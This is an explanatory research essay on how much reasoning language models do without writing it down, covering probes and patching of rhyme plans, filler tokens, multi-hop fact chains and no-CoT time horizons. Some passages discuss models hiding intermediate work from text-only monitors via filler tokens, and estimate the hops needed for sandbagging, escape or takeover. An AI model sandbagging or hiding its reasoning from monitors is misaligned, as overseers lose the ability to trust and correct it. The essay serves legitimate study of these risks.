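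These figures overstate how much the model must write during a search, because it doesn't have to rewrite the whole frontier after every step. It can still read earlier tokens, so it only has to write what changed. The KV cache also keeps details about each candidate that the model didn't write down, though only layers above the one that computed them can read them.

| Search | What each step has to write | Bits | Tokens at the ceiling |
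|---|---|---|---|
| One path with backtracking | one of 4 options, or a step back | 2.3 | 1 |
| 1,000 candidates, one extended at a time | which candidate and which option | 12 | 1 |
| 1,000 candidates, all extended by one level | yes or no for each of 4,000 extensions | 4,000 | about 235 |
| 1,000 candidates, all given new scores | an 8-bit score for each | 8,000 | about 470 |

The model needs few tokens per step to maintain a large frontier if only one candidate changes at a time. In the second row, it writes each new candidate as a reference to an earlier one plus one more option, so it doesn't have to copy the earlier one. It needs more tokens when a step changes many candidates.

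Writing only the changes saves tokens but leaves more for later positions to work out. To recover a complete path from references, the model must look up the last candidate, then the one it came from, and so on for up to 10 lookups. Each lookup depends on the previous result, so they may use up many layers. The model can avoid this by writing out the complete path from time to time, which takes 10 tokens for one path but 10,000 for the whole frontier.

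A model may also fail to learn a shorter way of writing. He and colleagues trained models to write only some of the running results in the permutation task, so that each pass had to combine several permutations. These models all performed at chance, and only models that wrote every result succeeded. With suitable training, four layers can track about 30 permutations in one pass, so at least the models that skipped only a few results may have failed because of their training rather than a lack of layers.

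### Which searches suit the token channel

Depth-first search with backtracking suits the sampled-token channel well. The current path is short, each step changes little, and the search commits to one option at a time, which a single token can record exactly. With one token per move, 10,000 tokens are enough to try about 5,000 options and step back from each. That is far too few to try a million paths, but the search doesn't have to use most of its tokens for tracking its position.

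Models' written reasoning often looks like this kind of search. Zhao and colleagues collected frequent phrases, including "Wait, hold on" for going back and "Let's try" for a new approach. A check followed by a change of strategy was 2.1 times as common in correct solutions as in incorrect ones. This is only a correlation, and the models may have learned the style from people, who also find it hard to keep many candidates in mind.

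The channel is a much worse fit for a search that has to revise many candidates at once. In the delivery example, suppose a road closes. A model working on one route has to recalculate only one length, but if it has kept 1,000 routes, the closure may change the lengths of hundreds of them, and the model has to write them down before the early layers can use them to choose what to try next. A continuous vector might let the model update many candidates together. With tokens alone, the model can keep fewer routes, but it may then have dropped the one that is now shortest.

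## Whether models carry plans and partial results from token to token

If a model kept more candidates during a search than it wrote down, it would have to hold the rest in its hidden states. Researchers have found plans and partial results in hidden states, but studies of ordinary transformers have not shown a plan improving from one position to the next.

Many of the experiments use rhyming couplets, because the first line limits how the second can end. Before the model writes the second line, a hidden state at the end of the first could be related to the second line's final word in several ways, and each needs a different test.

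| Finding | Test | What it would establish |
|---|---|---|
| The state predicts the word | train a small classifier to guess the word from the state | the information is present |
| The state causes the word | change the state and see whether the word changes | the model uses the information |
| Later positions improve the state | see whether the plan gets better from position to position, and whether each version depends on the one before | the model searches across tokens |

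A model would be carrying out an iterative search across tokens only if it improved its plan or partial result from one token to the next. A driver who picks a route before leaving and then follows it has a plan, but isn't searching on the way.

### Hidden states that predict later words

The usual classifier is a *linear probe*, which multiplies a hidden state $h$ by a learned matrix and turns the result into probabilities:

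$$f(h) = \mathrm{softmax}(Wh + b)$$

In the early study *Future Lens*, Pal, Sun and colleagues (2023) used probes of this kind and found that a single hidden state contains some information about tokens beyond the next one, though they did not call this planning.

How far ahead a probe can predict depends on the text. Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, trained probes on models from the Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 families. On ordinary text, accuracy fell with each additional token ahead, and at eight tokens the probes did no better than a guess based on how common each word is. In couplets, the rhyming word also came about eight tokens after the line break on average, yet probes at the line break predicted it far better. In the Gemma-3 family, their largest lead over probes one token later grew from 11 percentage points in the model with 1 billion parameters to 38 in the one with 27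 billion.

*Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) found a similar contrast between tasks. The hidden states of models trained on text from an artificial grammar carried information mainly about the next few tokens, while those of models trained to find paths through a graph also carried a lot of information about much later tokens.

Even if a probe can predict a model's later tokens, the model may not be planning them. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, give the example of a model that writes 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. A probe could predict many of the later tokens, but the task requires no planning. Similarly, the activations at the line break in a couplet might contain the rhyme only because attention copied it from the previous word, and later positions might never use the copy.

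The same caution applies when a probe finds options that the model didn't take. *Before the Choice* (2026) lists three possible reasons, more than one of which can be true at once. The state may simply describe the situation, including options the model doesn't take. The model may have worked out where each option leads. Or the probe itself may have learned to reconstruct the options.

*The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) shows that hidden states can predict something about an agent's choice even when changing those states does not reliably control it. The researchers trained a probe on the hidden states of up to 12 tokens at the end of the agent's reasoning, just before it named an action. The probe predicted how settled the choice was with a rank correlation of 0.77, compared with 0.64 for a prediction based on length. But when the researchers pushed the states toward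 a particular action, the agent switched to it in only 3.6% of cases, the same rate as for a push in a random direction. Replacing the states across the whole 12-token window with those from another run changed the action to that run's choice in 20.8% of cases at the best layer they tried.

In the same study, changing the written reasoning had strong effects. This fits the view that the text carries much of the information that matters, but the comparison is uneven because the probe measured how firm the agent's choice was, not which action it would choose, and the swap left the hidden states of all earlier reasoning unchanged.

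### Deliberate preparation and useful by-products

The hidden state at a position can contain information about tokens beyond the next one, even though the position outputs only a next-token prediction. Wu and colleagues compared two explanations. Under *pre-caching*, the model computes results early because later positions will use them. Under *breadcrumbs*, it computes only what helps with the current prediction, and this happens to help later positions too.

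To separate the two, they trained *myopic* models. In ordinary training, the losses at later positions also shape what earlier positions compute. Myopic training blocks this part of the gradient. It looks for weights $\tilde\theta$ that satisfy

$$\tilde\theta \in \arg\min_{\theta} \sum_i \ell_i(\tilde\theta, \dots, \tilde\theta, \theta)$$

The last slot holds the weights used at the current position $i$, and the other slots hold those used at earlier positions. The weights must be the best ones for the current prediction when those at earlier positions are held fixed. A myopic model can still read earlier positions, but its training never rewards a position for helping a later one. The *myopia gap* is how much a myopic model's loss exceeds an ordinary model's.

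The ordinary model did far better than the myopic model on the sine task, in which a random switch determines whether a position must add up the sines of ten earlier numbers. With the switch on 30% of the time, the ordinary model's loss was 0.003 and the myopic model's was 1.03, while always answering zero would give 1.26. The ordinary model computed the sines in advance even when the switch was on only 1% of the time, a rate at which about nine in ten of them are never used. Its loss at that rate was 0.096, compared with 1.10 for the myopic model.

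The result was very different for ordinary language. Wu and colleagues trained several versions of GPT-2, a small model with 124 million parameters, on passages of 64 tokens.

| Version of GPT-2 | Loss per token |
|---|---|
| Can't read earlier positions | 5.33 |
| Myopic | 3.40 |
| Ordinary | 3.28 |
| Myopic, but reading the hidden states of the ordinary model | 3.26 |

Reading earlier positions lowers the ordinary model's loss by 2.05 and the myopic model's by 1.93, or 94% as much, so breadcrumbs account for nearly all of the benefit. The last row shows that preparing for later tokens worsens the ordinary model's current predictions only slightly. A model that used the same past states but computed only what helped the current prediction had a loss only 0.02 lower.

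Preparation becomes more important in larger models. In the Pythia family, the gap grew with size from 70 million parameters to 2.8 billion, the largest model tested, though all of these models are tiny by current standards. Wu and colleagues also further trained Pythia models that had already gone through ordinary training, using 64-token passages that were too short to test for preparation over longer distances.

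In a multiplication task, they padded each number with zeros, which gave the model extra positions but no new information. Longer padding helped the ordinary model, which then got 99% of products of two five-digit numbers right, but it cut the myopic model's accuracy on these products from 39% to 5%. The ordinary model apparently used the zeros to prepare, which myopic training does not reward. The longer input may have hurt the myopic model by making it harder for attention to find the relevant digits.

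Pre-caching is a clear case of a partial result passing from one position to another without being output as a token. In the sine task, though, later positions only add up sines that earlier positions have fully computed.

### Changing a planned rhyme

To test whether a hidden state causes a later word, researchers change the state and let the model continue. In *activation patching*, they run the model on two prompts and copy a hidden state from one run into the other. Ma and Rui used a prompt whose first line ends with "She felt a sudden sense of fright" and another with "fear" in place of "fright". When they copied a state from the "fear" run into the "fright" run, the model wrote "and hoped that someone would appear".

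They tried this at the rhyming word itself and at the line break that follows it. The table shows how often the second line used the substituted rhyme when they replaced the states at one position in all layers.

| Model | Patch at the rhyming word | Patch at the line break |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | 85% | 67% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 90% | 0% |
| Qwen3-32B | 76% | 1% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 75% | 2% |

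Probes could read the rhyme at the line break in all three of the largest models, but only Gemma-3-27B used the rhyme information at that position. The other models continued to rely on the rhyming word in the first line. This reliance doesn't show that a model planned the rhyme, because any model must use "fright" to rhyme with it, and could do so at the very end of the second line without a plan.

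In Gemma-3-27B, which has 62 layers, the position that determines the rhyme shifts from the rhyming word to the line break at around layer 30. Ma and Rui traced this shift to five attention heads in layers 28 and 30 that copy the rhyme to the line break. Changing only what these heads passed on from the rhyming word produced the new rhyme 57% of the time, compared with 63% for replacing the whole hidden state at the best single layer. The patching results come from only five pairs of prompts, so the exact percentages are uncertain.

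The idea that models plan rhymes at the line break comes from *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), an Anthropic study of Claude 3.5 Haiku published on the company's Transformer Circuits Thread. The researchers broke the model's internal activity down into *features*, patterns that each tend to stand for one recognizable thing, such as a word or a sound, and traced which features led to which outputs.

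One prompt was the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", which the model completed with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for the sound of "it" became active at the end of the first line. At the line break, before the model had written any of the second line, those features activated features for "rabbit" and "habit", which both rhyme with "grab it".

When Lindsey and colleagues then suppressed the "rabbit" features, the model tended to end the line with "habit" and also changed the words leading up to it. In one case it wrote "His hunger was a powerful habit". Suppressing both words and adding a feature for "green" affected the ending only when they did it at the line break. In a random sample of 25 poems, the model ended its line with the word they had added, "green" or "rabbit", in 70% of cases.

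Features for planned words appeared in only about half of the poems examined. The model may not always plan, or the method may have missed some of the features. Adding "green" shows only that a strong signal at the line break can control the ending. The suppression experiment is better evidence that the model uses a plan of its own, because it removes a signal that was already there.

The two candidate words are also the closest thing in this work to the start of a search, because the model had more than one option available and later wrote one of them. But this could easily happen within a single forward pass, and the study did not find that the model compared the options again at later positions.

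### How far ahead the plan reaches

Hanna and Ameisen argue that planning requires a state that does two things. It causes the model to produce a particular later word, which they call *forward planning*, and it shapes the words in between so that the later word fits, which they call *backward planning*.

A short example is "Someone who handles financial records is", which a model should continue with "an accountant". To choose "an" over "a", it has to anticipate the noun. Among the Qwen3 models studied, only the largest, with 14 billion parameters, reliably chose "an" where it was needed. Its features for "accountant" were active before it wrote the article. Suppressing such features made "an" less likely, and strengthening them fivefold made it more likely in cases where a model had failed. The plan reaches only two words ahead, but the anticipated noun does affect the choice of article.

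Couplets were harder. Hanna and Ameisen weakened the features for the original rhyme at the end of the first line and strengthened those for a new one. The largest model then produced the new rhyme about 40% of the time, compared with about 60% for its ordinary rhymes. They also removed the last word of the second line it had written and had the model fill it in while still steering it toward the new rhyme. It found the new rhyme no more often after this line than after the original. So the model planned ahead, but there was little sign that it had prepared the rest of the line for the new rhyme.

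Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) reached a more positive conclusion in *What's the plan?*. They tested 23 open models, with 1 to 32 billion parameters, by *steering*, which adds a fixed vector to one hidden state. To change a rhyme from "sick" to "pain", for instance, they subtracted the average state for lines that rhyme with "sick" from the average for lines that rhyme with "pain", and added 1.5 times the difference to the hidden state. Most models then produced the new rhyme nearly as often as they rhymed without steering.

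To look for backward planning, Maar and colleagues removed the first line and the last word of the second, then had the model fill in the missing word. Only the rest of the second line could suggest the rhyme, yet all the models restored the intended rhyme more often than chance. For example, steering had changed one model's line from "Soaring above where true joy will sing" to "Soaring above bathed in a golden light", where "golden" makes "light" a likely ending.

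The two studies may disagree less than it seems. Removing the first line makes the test more sensitive to small hints in the wording, while the push in Hanna and Ameisen's test may have been strong enough to hide them. The hints could also come from plans made late in the line. Hanna and Ameisen found that Qwen3-14B sometimes activates a feature for "night" just before writing the phrase "in the night". Such a plan covers only the last few words of the line.

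Maar and colleagues also found that steering toward a different answer to a question changed the choice between "a" and "an" in all 23 models. Planning a word or two ahead therefore seems common, but the evidence for planning a whole line is limited to a few models.

### Results that form in too late a layer

In Gemma-3-27B, the line break controls the rhyme only from around layer 30, so by the access rule, later positions can use the rhyme information stored there only in higher layers. This matters little in a couplet, because the model uses the rhyme mainly to choose words, which happens near the top of the stack. The rule matters more when a partial result is the input to another lookup.

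Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024), in *Hopping Too Late*, studied this with questions such as "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is". To answer, a model has to identify the performer, John Lennon, and then his spouse, Yoko Ono. They built 82,020 questions of this form and tested six models with 32 to 80 layers. For each model, they removed the questions it could still answer when part of the prompt was missing, as in "The spouse of Imagine is", because these might need only one lookup.

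To see what a hidden state represented, the researchers inserted it into a separate prompt that led the model to describe it in words. They could read the performer's name at the end of "Imagine" in 41% to 78% of cases, usually in an early layer. The spouse appeared later, at the last word of the prompt. In Llama 3 8B, which has 32 layers, when the model answered correctly, the performer's name first appeared at about layer 9 on average and the spouse at about layer 14. When it answered wrongly, the averages were about 12 and 17.

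That timing suggests some errors arise as in the *Hamlet* example, where the model identifies the author only after the layers for the next lookup have run. In Llama 2 13B and Pythia 6.9B, however, the performer appeared slightly earlier when the answer was wrong.

Biran and colleagues tested the explanation by *back-patching*. They recorded the hidden state at one position after a late layer $\ell_s$, ran the same prompt again, and inserted the state at an earlier layer $\ell_t$:

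$$h_i^{\ell_t} \leftarrow h_i^{\ell_s}, \qquad \ell_t < \ell_s$$

For example, moving a state from layer 20 to layer 8 of a 32-layer model sends it through layers 9 to 20 a second time. The chain of computation is then 44 layers long instead of 32, although the weights haven't changed.

Back-patching was tested on questions that the models got wrong even though they answered both halves correctly when asked separately. It could correct 32% to 66% of these wrong answers, depending on the model and on which of two positions was patched. The highest figure was for Pythia 6.9B, and the lowest for Llama 2 13B.

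These figures are upper limits. A correction counted if any pair of layers worked, and a model with 32 layers has 496 pairs with the source above the target, so some of the successes could be luck. But at the last word of the prompt, the patches that worked tended to put a state from an upper layer into a low one, as one would expect if the model had needed more layers to finish.

This is direct evidence that the access rule affects a model's answers. The rule follows from the architecture, but the architecture alone doesn't establish whether the rule ever causes a wrong answer. When back-patching artificially provides the access that the rule excludes, many wrong answers become right.

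Each model also gave the right answer when the prompt itself named John Lennon. Biran and colleagues selected the questions to ensure this.

### Whether later positions improve a plan

In the rhyme studies, the models seem to keep retrieving a stored rhyme after the line break instead of revising it. In Gemma2 9B, Maar and colleagues identified two attention heads, in layers 30 and 31, that attend to the end of the first line at every token of the second. In four couplets that the researchers examined closely, these heads accounted for 59% to 93% of the effect of steering, but they mostly affected word choice near the end of the second line.

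Hanna and Ameisen describe a similar process in Qwen3. The model writes much of the second line without planning the rhyme. Features that signal the line is about to end then cause attention to retrieve the rhyming sound from the end of the first line, and the model uses that sound to choose the last word.

Ma and Rui's patches give more direct evidence. Replacing the states of all layers at a single position *after* the line break never produced the substituted rhyme in any of their models. If each position built on the plan from the previous position, changing that plan should have affected the ending at least some of the time. The result is consistent with every position reading from the original source. It doesn't rule out gradual improvement, because a plan spread over several positions could survive a change to one of them.

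A couplet is also a poor test of whether a model improves its plan from position to position, because once the model has found "rabbit", there is little left to improve. A better test would use a problem in which the first plan is usually bad, such as the delivery route. The model would write text unrelated to the answer while researchers read the current route from its hidden states. If the route became shorter from position to position, they could restore an earlier, longer route and see whether the later ones became longer too. The layer limit would still cap the number of improvements.

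Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) studied the network inside Leela Chess Zero, a strong open-source chess program. According to *Understanding Decision-Making Mechanisms in Neural Routing Solvers* (2026), its hidden states contain the best move several turns ahead, and in some positions the network's choice of current move depends on this information. This supports dxu's expectation that such a network looks ahead internally. But the network does so in one pass through its layers, so the result is evidence of a short computation within a pass, not of one that continues from pass to pass.

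The clearest contrast with a transformer is a recurrent network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto marked squares. Planning ahead is useful because a bad push can make the puzzle impossible to solve. Taufeeque and colleagues trained probes that could read the network's actions from its hidden state about 50 steps in advance. When they changed the hidden state, the network's later actions changed accordingly, so the plan causes the actions.

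Taufeeque and colleagues (2024) and Bush and colleagues (2025) found that this network also improves its plan when it gets extra time to compute before it moves. It doesn't need to write anything down, because its hidden state after one step goes back into the same layers at the next. An ordinary transformer can't get this kind of extra computation from added positions unless it writes about the problem.

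## How much step-by-step work models do without writing it down

Researchers can also measure unwritten reasoning without looking inside a model. They ask harder and harder questions, requiring an immediate answer to each, until the model fails. If the number of layers limits unwritten work, extra positions should help a model up to some point and then stop helping. Scores on these tests have risen a lot, most of all with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, but greater depth is only one possible cause.

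### What filler tokens can add

Filler tokens are tokens with no content for the task, such as a row of dots or the numbers from 1 to 300. Placing them between a question and the answer gives the model more positions to work at in parallel, but no more steps in sequence because of the layer rule.

Greenblatt (2025), in *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats*, tested models on arithmetic problems like this one:

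$$(77 - (-56)) - \left(-65 - \left\lfloor \frac{-35 \times 23}{30} \right\rfloor \times (-68)\right)$$

The brackets around the fraction mean rounding down. Five of the six operations form a chain, in which each operation after the first uses the previous result. Multiplying −35 by 23 gives −805, dividing by 30 and rounding down gives −27, and multiplying by −68 gives 1,836. Subtracting that from −65 gives −1,901, and subtracting that from 133 gives 2,034. Only 77 − (−56), which gives the 133, can be computed separately from this chain.

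Filler can't shorten this chain, but multiplying two-digit numbers can itself be split into parts, which separate positions could work out at the same time. If a step then takes fewer layers, more are left for later steps. Filler could therefore help with a mostly serial problem. Greenblatt likewise notes that it can help with very serial problems, even though it can't remove the limit set by the layers.

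### From no gain to a clear gain

The early language models Claude 2 and GPT-3.5 did no better with filler tokens on common question-answering and mathematics benchmarks than when they answered directly, as Pfau, Merrill and Bowman noted in *Let's Think Dot by Dot* (2024). They showed that small transformers could learn to use filler on certain algorithmic tasks, and could then perform as well as with a written chain of thought. But the training had to include worked solutions whose steps could run in parallel. Whether larger models would learn to use filler without special training remained open.

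Greenblatt found that many had. Each model saw ten solved examples and then had to give a number with no working. In some runs the prompt counted to 100 before the answer, and in others it repeated the problem until there were ten copies. These are the results on the arithmetic problems:

| Model | Answer at once | With filler | With ten copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 53.2% | 31.8% | 68.3% |
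| Claude Opus 4.5 | 46.8% | 58.7% | 59.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 43.2% | 56.8% | 60.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | 25.0% | 26.2% | 33.3% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 16.7% | 18.0% | 17.2% |
| GPT-4 | 10.5% | 10.3% | 10.8% |

On 907 mostly easy competition problems, Opus 4.5 rose from 45% to 51% with either repetition or filler. The oldest model with a measurable gain was Claude 3 Opus, so the ability had existed for some time before anyone reported it. Filler is less reliable than repetition. It badly hurt Gemini 3 Pro on arithmetic but raised its score on the competition problems by about seven points.

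The prompt told the models that the filler would give them extra space to process the problem, which might have worked as encouragement. When Greenblatt kept that sentence but left out the filler, Opus 4.5 scored 45.8%, close to its usual 45.2%. When the prompt included the filler numbers but called them "distractor tokens", the model scored 51.1%. So the improvement came from the extra positions rather than how the prompt described them.

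The gains also level off. Opus 4.5's accuracy on arithmetic rose from 46% with one copy of the problem to 55% with two and 60% with five, but was still 60% with forty. If every added position allowed another step, accuracy should be higher with forty copies than with five. A fixed depth would make the gains level off, but the leveling off is weak evidence for it on its own, because very long filler may also make it harder for attention to find the problem. Counting to 1,000 helped Opus 4.5 slightly less than counting to 100.

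Repeating the problem has an advantage over plain filler. In the first copy, the model's computation at early words can't use anything that comes later, including the question. In the second copy, every position has access to the whole problem. Repetition therefore partly lifts the one-way restriction behind the theorem by Chen and colleagues, without adding a layer.

### What happens at the filler positions

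Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026), in *Reading Between the Dots*, looked inside two open models, DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2, as they used filler. One task is to add two facts, such as the atomic numbers of tungsten and carbon. Another is to solve a chain of equations, such as finding 3da − 79 when ab = 51 and da = 2ab − 21. Starting from 51, the model has to compute 102, 81, 243 and finally 164.

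In DeepSeek V3, filler raised accuracy on the equations from 31% to 61%, but on the two facts only from 21% to 24%, even though the fact lookups are independent and might be expected to benefit most. When the model failed on the equations without filler, it may have had trouble fitting all the work into the few positions at the end of the question. It probably wasn't running out of depth, because four calculations should fit easily into about 60 layers.

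To see where the model did this work, Brauer and colleagues used the *logit lens*, which applies the language-model head to hidden states from the middle of the stack and shows which tokens score highest. Without filler, the values in the chain of equations appeared one after another at the answer position, with the early ones in lower layers and the answer near the top. With 25 dots, the same values appeared in the same layer order but spread across the dots. When the model wrote out its reasoning, each value appeared just before the place where the model wrote it. Filler therefore seems to spread the work of one pass over more positions, while writing out the reasoning starts a new pass for each step. Brauer and colleagues caution that this comparison is visual and comes from a single task.

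The model uses what it stores at the dots. In 409 pairs of questions with the same arithmetic but a different middle value, the researchers copied only the cached keys and values at 100 filler positions from one question to the other. The other question's answer typically rose from 236th to 15th in the model's ranking of possible answers. The model's answer changed in 35% of cases but became the other question's answer in only 6%, so the swap disrupted the computation more often than it replaced it.

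Filler placed before the question didn't help, as expected if filler positions are useful only when they can draw on information from the question. Kimi K2.5, a version trained to reason, wrote its own dots or numbers in 71% of attempts when asked to, and its accuracy on the equations rose from 29% to 39% with 25 dots and 46% with 25 numbers. A monitor that read only the text would have learned nothing from those tokens, but an automatic method with access to the hidden states recovered the intermediate values in 82% to 94% of cases where the answer was right.

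### Chains of facts

Arithmetic leaves some doubt about how many serial steps a model takes, because the model can do parts of a calculation in parallel. Questions that chain facts together, like those of Biran and colleagues, are more clearly serial. For example, "What element has atomic number (the age at which Tesla died)?" takes two lookups, or *hops*.

A model may answer these questions correctly without making the hops. For example, a model asked which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born might answer "United States" because her name often appeared near those words in training, or because it guessed a frequent host. Yang, Kassner and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, therefore dropped questions whose starting point and answer might have appeared together in training.

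*Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) describes a stricter experiment, which trains models on invented facts that no earlier text could have connected. Models including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o failed to combine two invented facts but could combine an invented fact with a real one. Each model had the same number of layers in both cases, so the failure must come from how training stored the new facts, perhaps in layers where the other lookup couldn't use them in time.

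Results on real facts have improved. Greenblatt (2026), in *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning*, reports that Gemini 3 Pro answered 60% of two-hop questions and 34% of three-hop questions without a written chain of thought ("no-CoT"). Claude Opus 4 answered 31% and 7%, better than the newer Opus 4.5. According to Brauer and colleagues, Gemini's 34% was with 300 counting tokens as filler, and it scored 18% without them. This near doubling again suggests that models often fail well before they run out of layers.

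### Task length without a chain of thought

To compare models across many kinds of task, *Think Fast*, a June 2026 paper by Gould and colleagues, uses the time that people need. A model's *50% time horizon* is the length of task, in human working time, at which it succeeds half the time. The researchers give the model tasks of many lengths, correct its scores for lucky guesses, and fit a curve:

$$p(t) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{s}}$$

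Here $t$ is how long a person takes, $p(t)$ is the model's chance of success, $h$ is the horizon and $s$ sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. In the main version, the model has to give a short answer immediately on 31 benchmarks.

GPT-5.5 had a horizon of 3.0 minutes, with a confidence interval from 50 seconds to 62 minutes. *GPT-6 Astra can do a lot of multi-hop reasoning* (Subramani, 2026) reports that horizons had earlier doubled about once a year. Using data up to April 2026, *Think Fast* gave a median forecast that horizons could exceed 7 minutes by 2028, and expected them to reach 30 minutes by the end of the decade.

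Then the team ran its tests on GPT-6 Astra. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* (2026) puts the model's time horizon between 8 minutes and an hour, and probably between 15 and 40 minutes, which is years ahead of the forecast. The estimate is imprecise because the tests had become too easy. Astra scored at least 98% on 10 of 37 benchmarks, and a curve fitted to the 31 short-answer benchmarks gives 2.5 hours with no upper limit. The team therefore added ten imaginary benchmarks of 2 to 96 hours and assumed Astra would fail all of them, which lowered the estimate to 19 minutes. Leaving out the benchmarks Astra had nearly mastered gave 9 minutes instead.

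A commenter objected that the imaginary failures are an assumption the data don't support. The team replied that a horizon of many hours is implausible when Astra still does poorly on some short puzzles. Both arguments are reasonable, and the raw scores are more reliable than the horizon estimate.

| Benchmark | GPT-5.5 | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics | 39% | 77% |
| ARC-AGI-2, abstract pattern puzzles | 1% | 55% |
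| Chains of lookups | 63% | 100% |
| Chess puzzles | 34% | 78% |
| Sudoku | 25% | 31% |
| KenKen, a number puzzle | 3% | 15% |

Sudoku and KenKen are especially relevant here because people usually solve them by trying numbers and going back when one fails. Astra remains weak at both. It scores 78% on chess puzzles, but a network can learn to recognize many good moves without searching for them.

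Even a precise horizon wouldn't measure the number of steps a model does. With the imaginary benchmarks included, the fitted curve for Astra is shallow: its success rate falls from 80% on tasks that take a person 90 seconds to 20% on tasks that take about four hours. Horizons for single benchmarks range from 15 seconds for KenKen to 2.6 hours for spotting sabotage in records of an AI agent's actions. The sabotage task takes a person hours mainly because there is so much to read, whereas a transformer processes the text in parallel.

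Filler still helped Astra, whose score on competition mathematics rose by 12 points when it counted to 500. That was about twice what Opus 4.5 had gained on similar problems, and counting to 1,000 did no better. Greenblatt had earlier estimated that repeating a problem lengthens the horizon by about 1.3 times in models that can benefit from it, which is small compared with the jump from GPT-5.5 to Astra. More room to work in parallel at the end of the prompt therefore probably doesn't explain the whole jump.

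### The link to the number of layers

Gould and colleagues also compared 35 open models of different sizes. As Yudelson quotes them in *Tentative claim* (2026), doubling the horizon takes either 4.2 times as many parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) or 1.3 times as many layers. If layers were the true cause, doubling them would make the horizon about six times as long, because it takes about 2.6 successive increases of 1.3 times to double the number of layers, and each increase doubles the horizon.

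But models with more layers usually have more parameters too, and they may also be newer, with better training data. The figures of 4.2 and 1.3 describe the same set of models in two ways, so comparing them can't show which of these changes was responsible for the result. *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* (2026) mentions several confounders in these experiments and says the researchers aren't very confident in the exact number.

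Yudelson's post estimates that horizons with a chain of thought are up to eight doublings longer than those without one. Closing a gap of eight doublings would take a model about 8 times as deep if measured in layers ($1.3^8 \approx 8.2$), but about 100,000 times as large if measured in parameters ($4.2^8 \approx 97{,}000$). Yudelson first warned about the eightfold increase in depth, but became less worried after deciding that parameters were the better measure.

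A controlled comparison would vary the depth and hold everything else as constant as possible. The small-transformer experiments by He and colleagues came closer to this. Each time the number of layers doubled, a model could track nearly four times as many permutations. So performance on a single task can grow more than proportionally with depth, at least where a model can combine steps in parallel, but we can't infer the right figure for a mixed set of human tasks from this result.

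### Long chains of simple arithmetic

LatentMathBench, a benchmark from September 2026, comes closer to counting steps. Each problem gives starting values for a few variables and then a list of short instructions, such as setting b to b − d and then d to a + 1. The model must then give the final value of one variable as a single number. The tester checked that the models used zero reasoning tokens. Every instruction ends with a comment inviting the model to work out the new value silently, which gives it a few positions to do so.

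At a 50% success rate, Astra could handle chains about four times as long as the next best OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and about seven times as long as GPT-4. OpenAI has said that Astra's depth is within a factor of two of GPT-4's, although Astra reportedly runs some of its layers more than once.

Part of the lead came from guessing. On long problems with a single variable, Astra could often predict the result without doing all the steps, because multiplication and division make some results more likely than others. For example, if the last instruction divides a number from 0 to 9 by 7 and rounds down, the answer is 0 for seven of the ten possible inputs and 1 for the rest. A model can answer 0 without doing the earlier steps and still be right most of the time.

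Two new versions of the test removed these operations. One uses only swaps between variables, and the other uses addition, subtraction and exclusive or, which compares two numbers bit by bit and gives a 1 wherever they differ. All of these operations can produce any value, so the last step no longer reveals the answer. Every model did worse on the new versions, but Astra still led by a factor of about three.

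The redesign prevents guessing, but a model can still reduce the depth it needs by combining steps. In a permutation task, for example, it can merge neighboring swaps in parallel. Mixing addition with XOR makes this harder, because the combined effect of several instructions rarely reduces to a short rule. But if the values stay between 0 and 15, a 16-entry table can describe the combined effect of any series of instructions on one variable. A model that solves three times as many steps as another therefore does not necessarily perform three times as many in sequence.

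Subramani's test used facts instead of arithmetic. Each model answered each of 24 prompts at least 20 times with no reasoning tokens. The most informative prompts are four versions of one question that share an ending but start further and further back. All four point to a city whose airport bears an inventor's name. The model has to count the letters in the inventor's surname and then name the element with that atomic number.

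| How the question identifies the city | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| By name, as Belgrade | 100% | 30% |
| As the last capital downstream on the Danube | 70% | 0% |
| The same, with the river described as the longest through Ulm | 62% | 4% |
| The same, with Ulm described as Einstein's birthplace | 20% | 0% |

Einstein's birthplace is very well known, so Astra probably didn't fail the last version because it lacked the knowledge. Its accuracy fell by 42 points when the chain got one lookup longer, which looks like a limit on the length of the chain. However, this is only one question, and a model might guess the inventor without finding the city, because few airports are named after inventors. The steady decline suggests that Astra didn't simply guess.

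When some of the facts are fairly rare, Subramani puts Astra's limit at four to five hops and Sol's at two to three. Both limits are far lower than in LatentMathBench. One reason may be that LatentMathBench lists the instructions in the order a model has to carry them out, so the model can start while it is still reading. In Subramani's questions, the fact needed first comes at the end, so the model has only the last few positions to work through the whole chain. Looking up a rare fact may also take more layers than adding two small numbers.

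Subramani estimates that people who know the facts could answer each question Astra missed in less than two minutes, yet Astra's time horizon is supposed to be 15 to 40 minutes. Subramani also guesses that simple *sandbagging*, where a model deliberately does badly on a test, takes no more than about three hops. If so, Astra can already do it without writing anything. Sandbagging that survives many attempts to detect it would take more hops, and escaping or taking over would take many.

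### Finding the cause of a longer chain

Astra's lead is smaller on tests where it is harder to skip steps. The lead is roughly 5 to 13 times over GPT-5.5 in time horizon, four times over Sol on the original LatentMathBench, three times on the new versions, and about two times in hops between facts. The comparison is loose because the units and the older models differ, but it suggests that much of the improvement in time horizon doesn't come from doing more steps without writing them down.

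Memorization is the easiest explanation to check. Subramani suspected that Astra's training had included the test problems, but dropped the idea after Astra also solved newly written ones. New questions rule out memorized answers, but they can still contain familiar combinations of facts. Using invented facts and random numbers in the questions rules out those combinations too.

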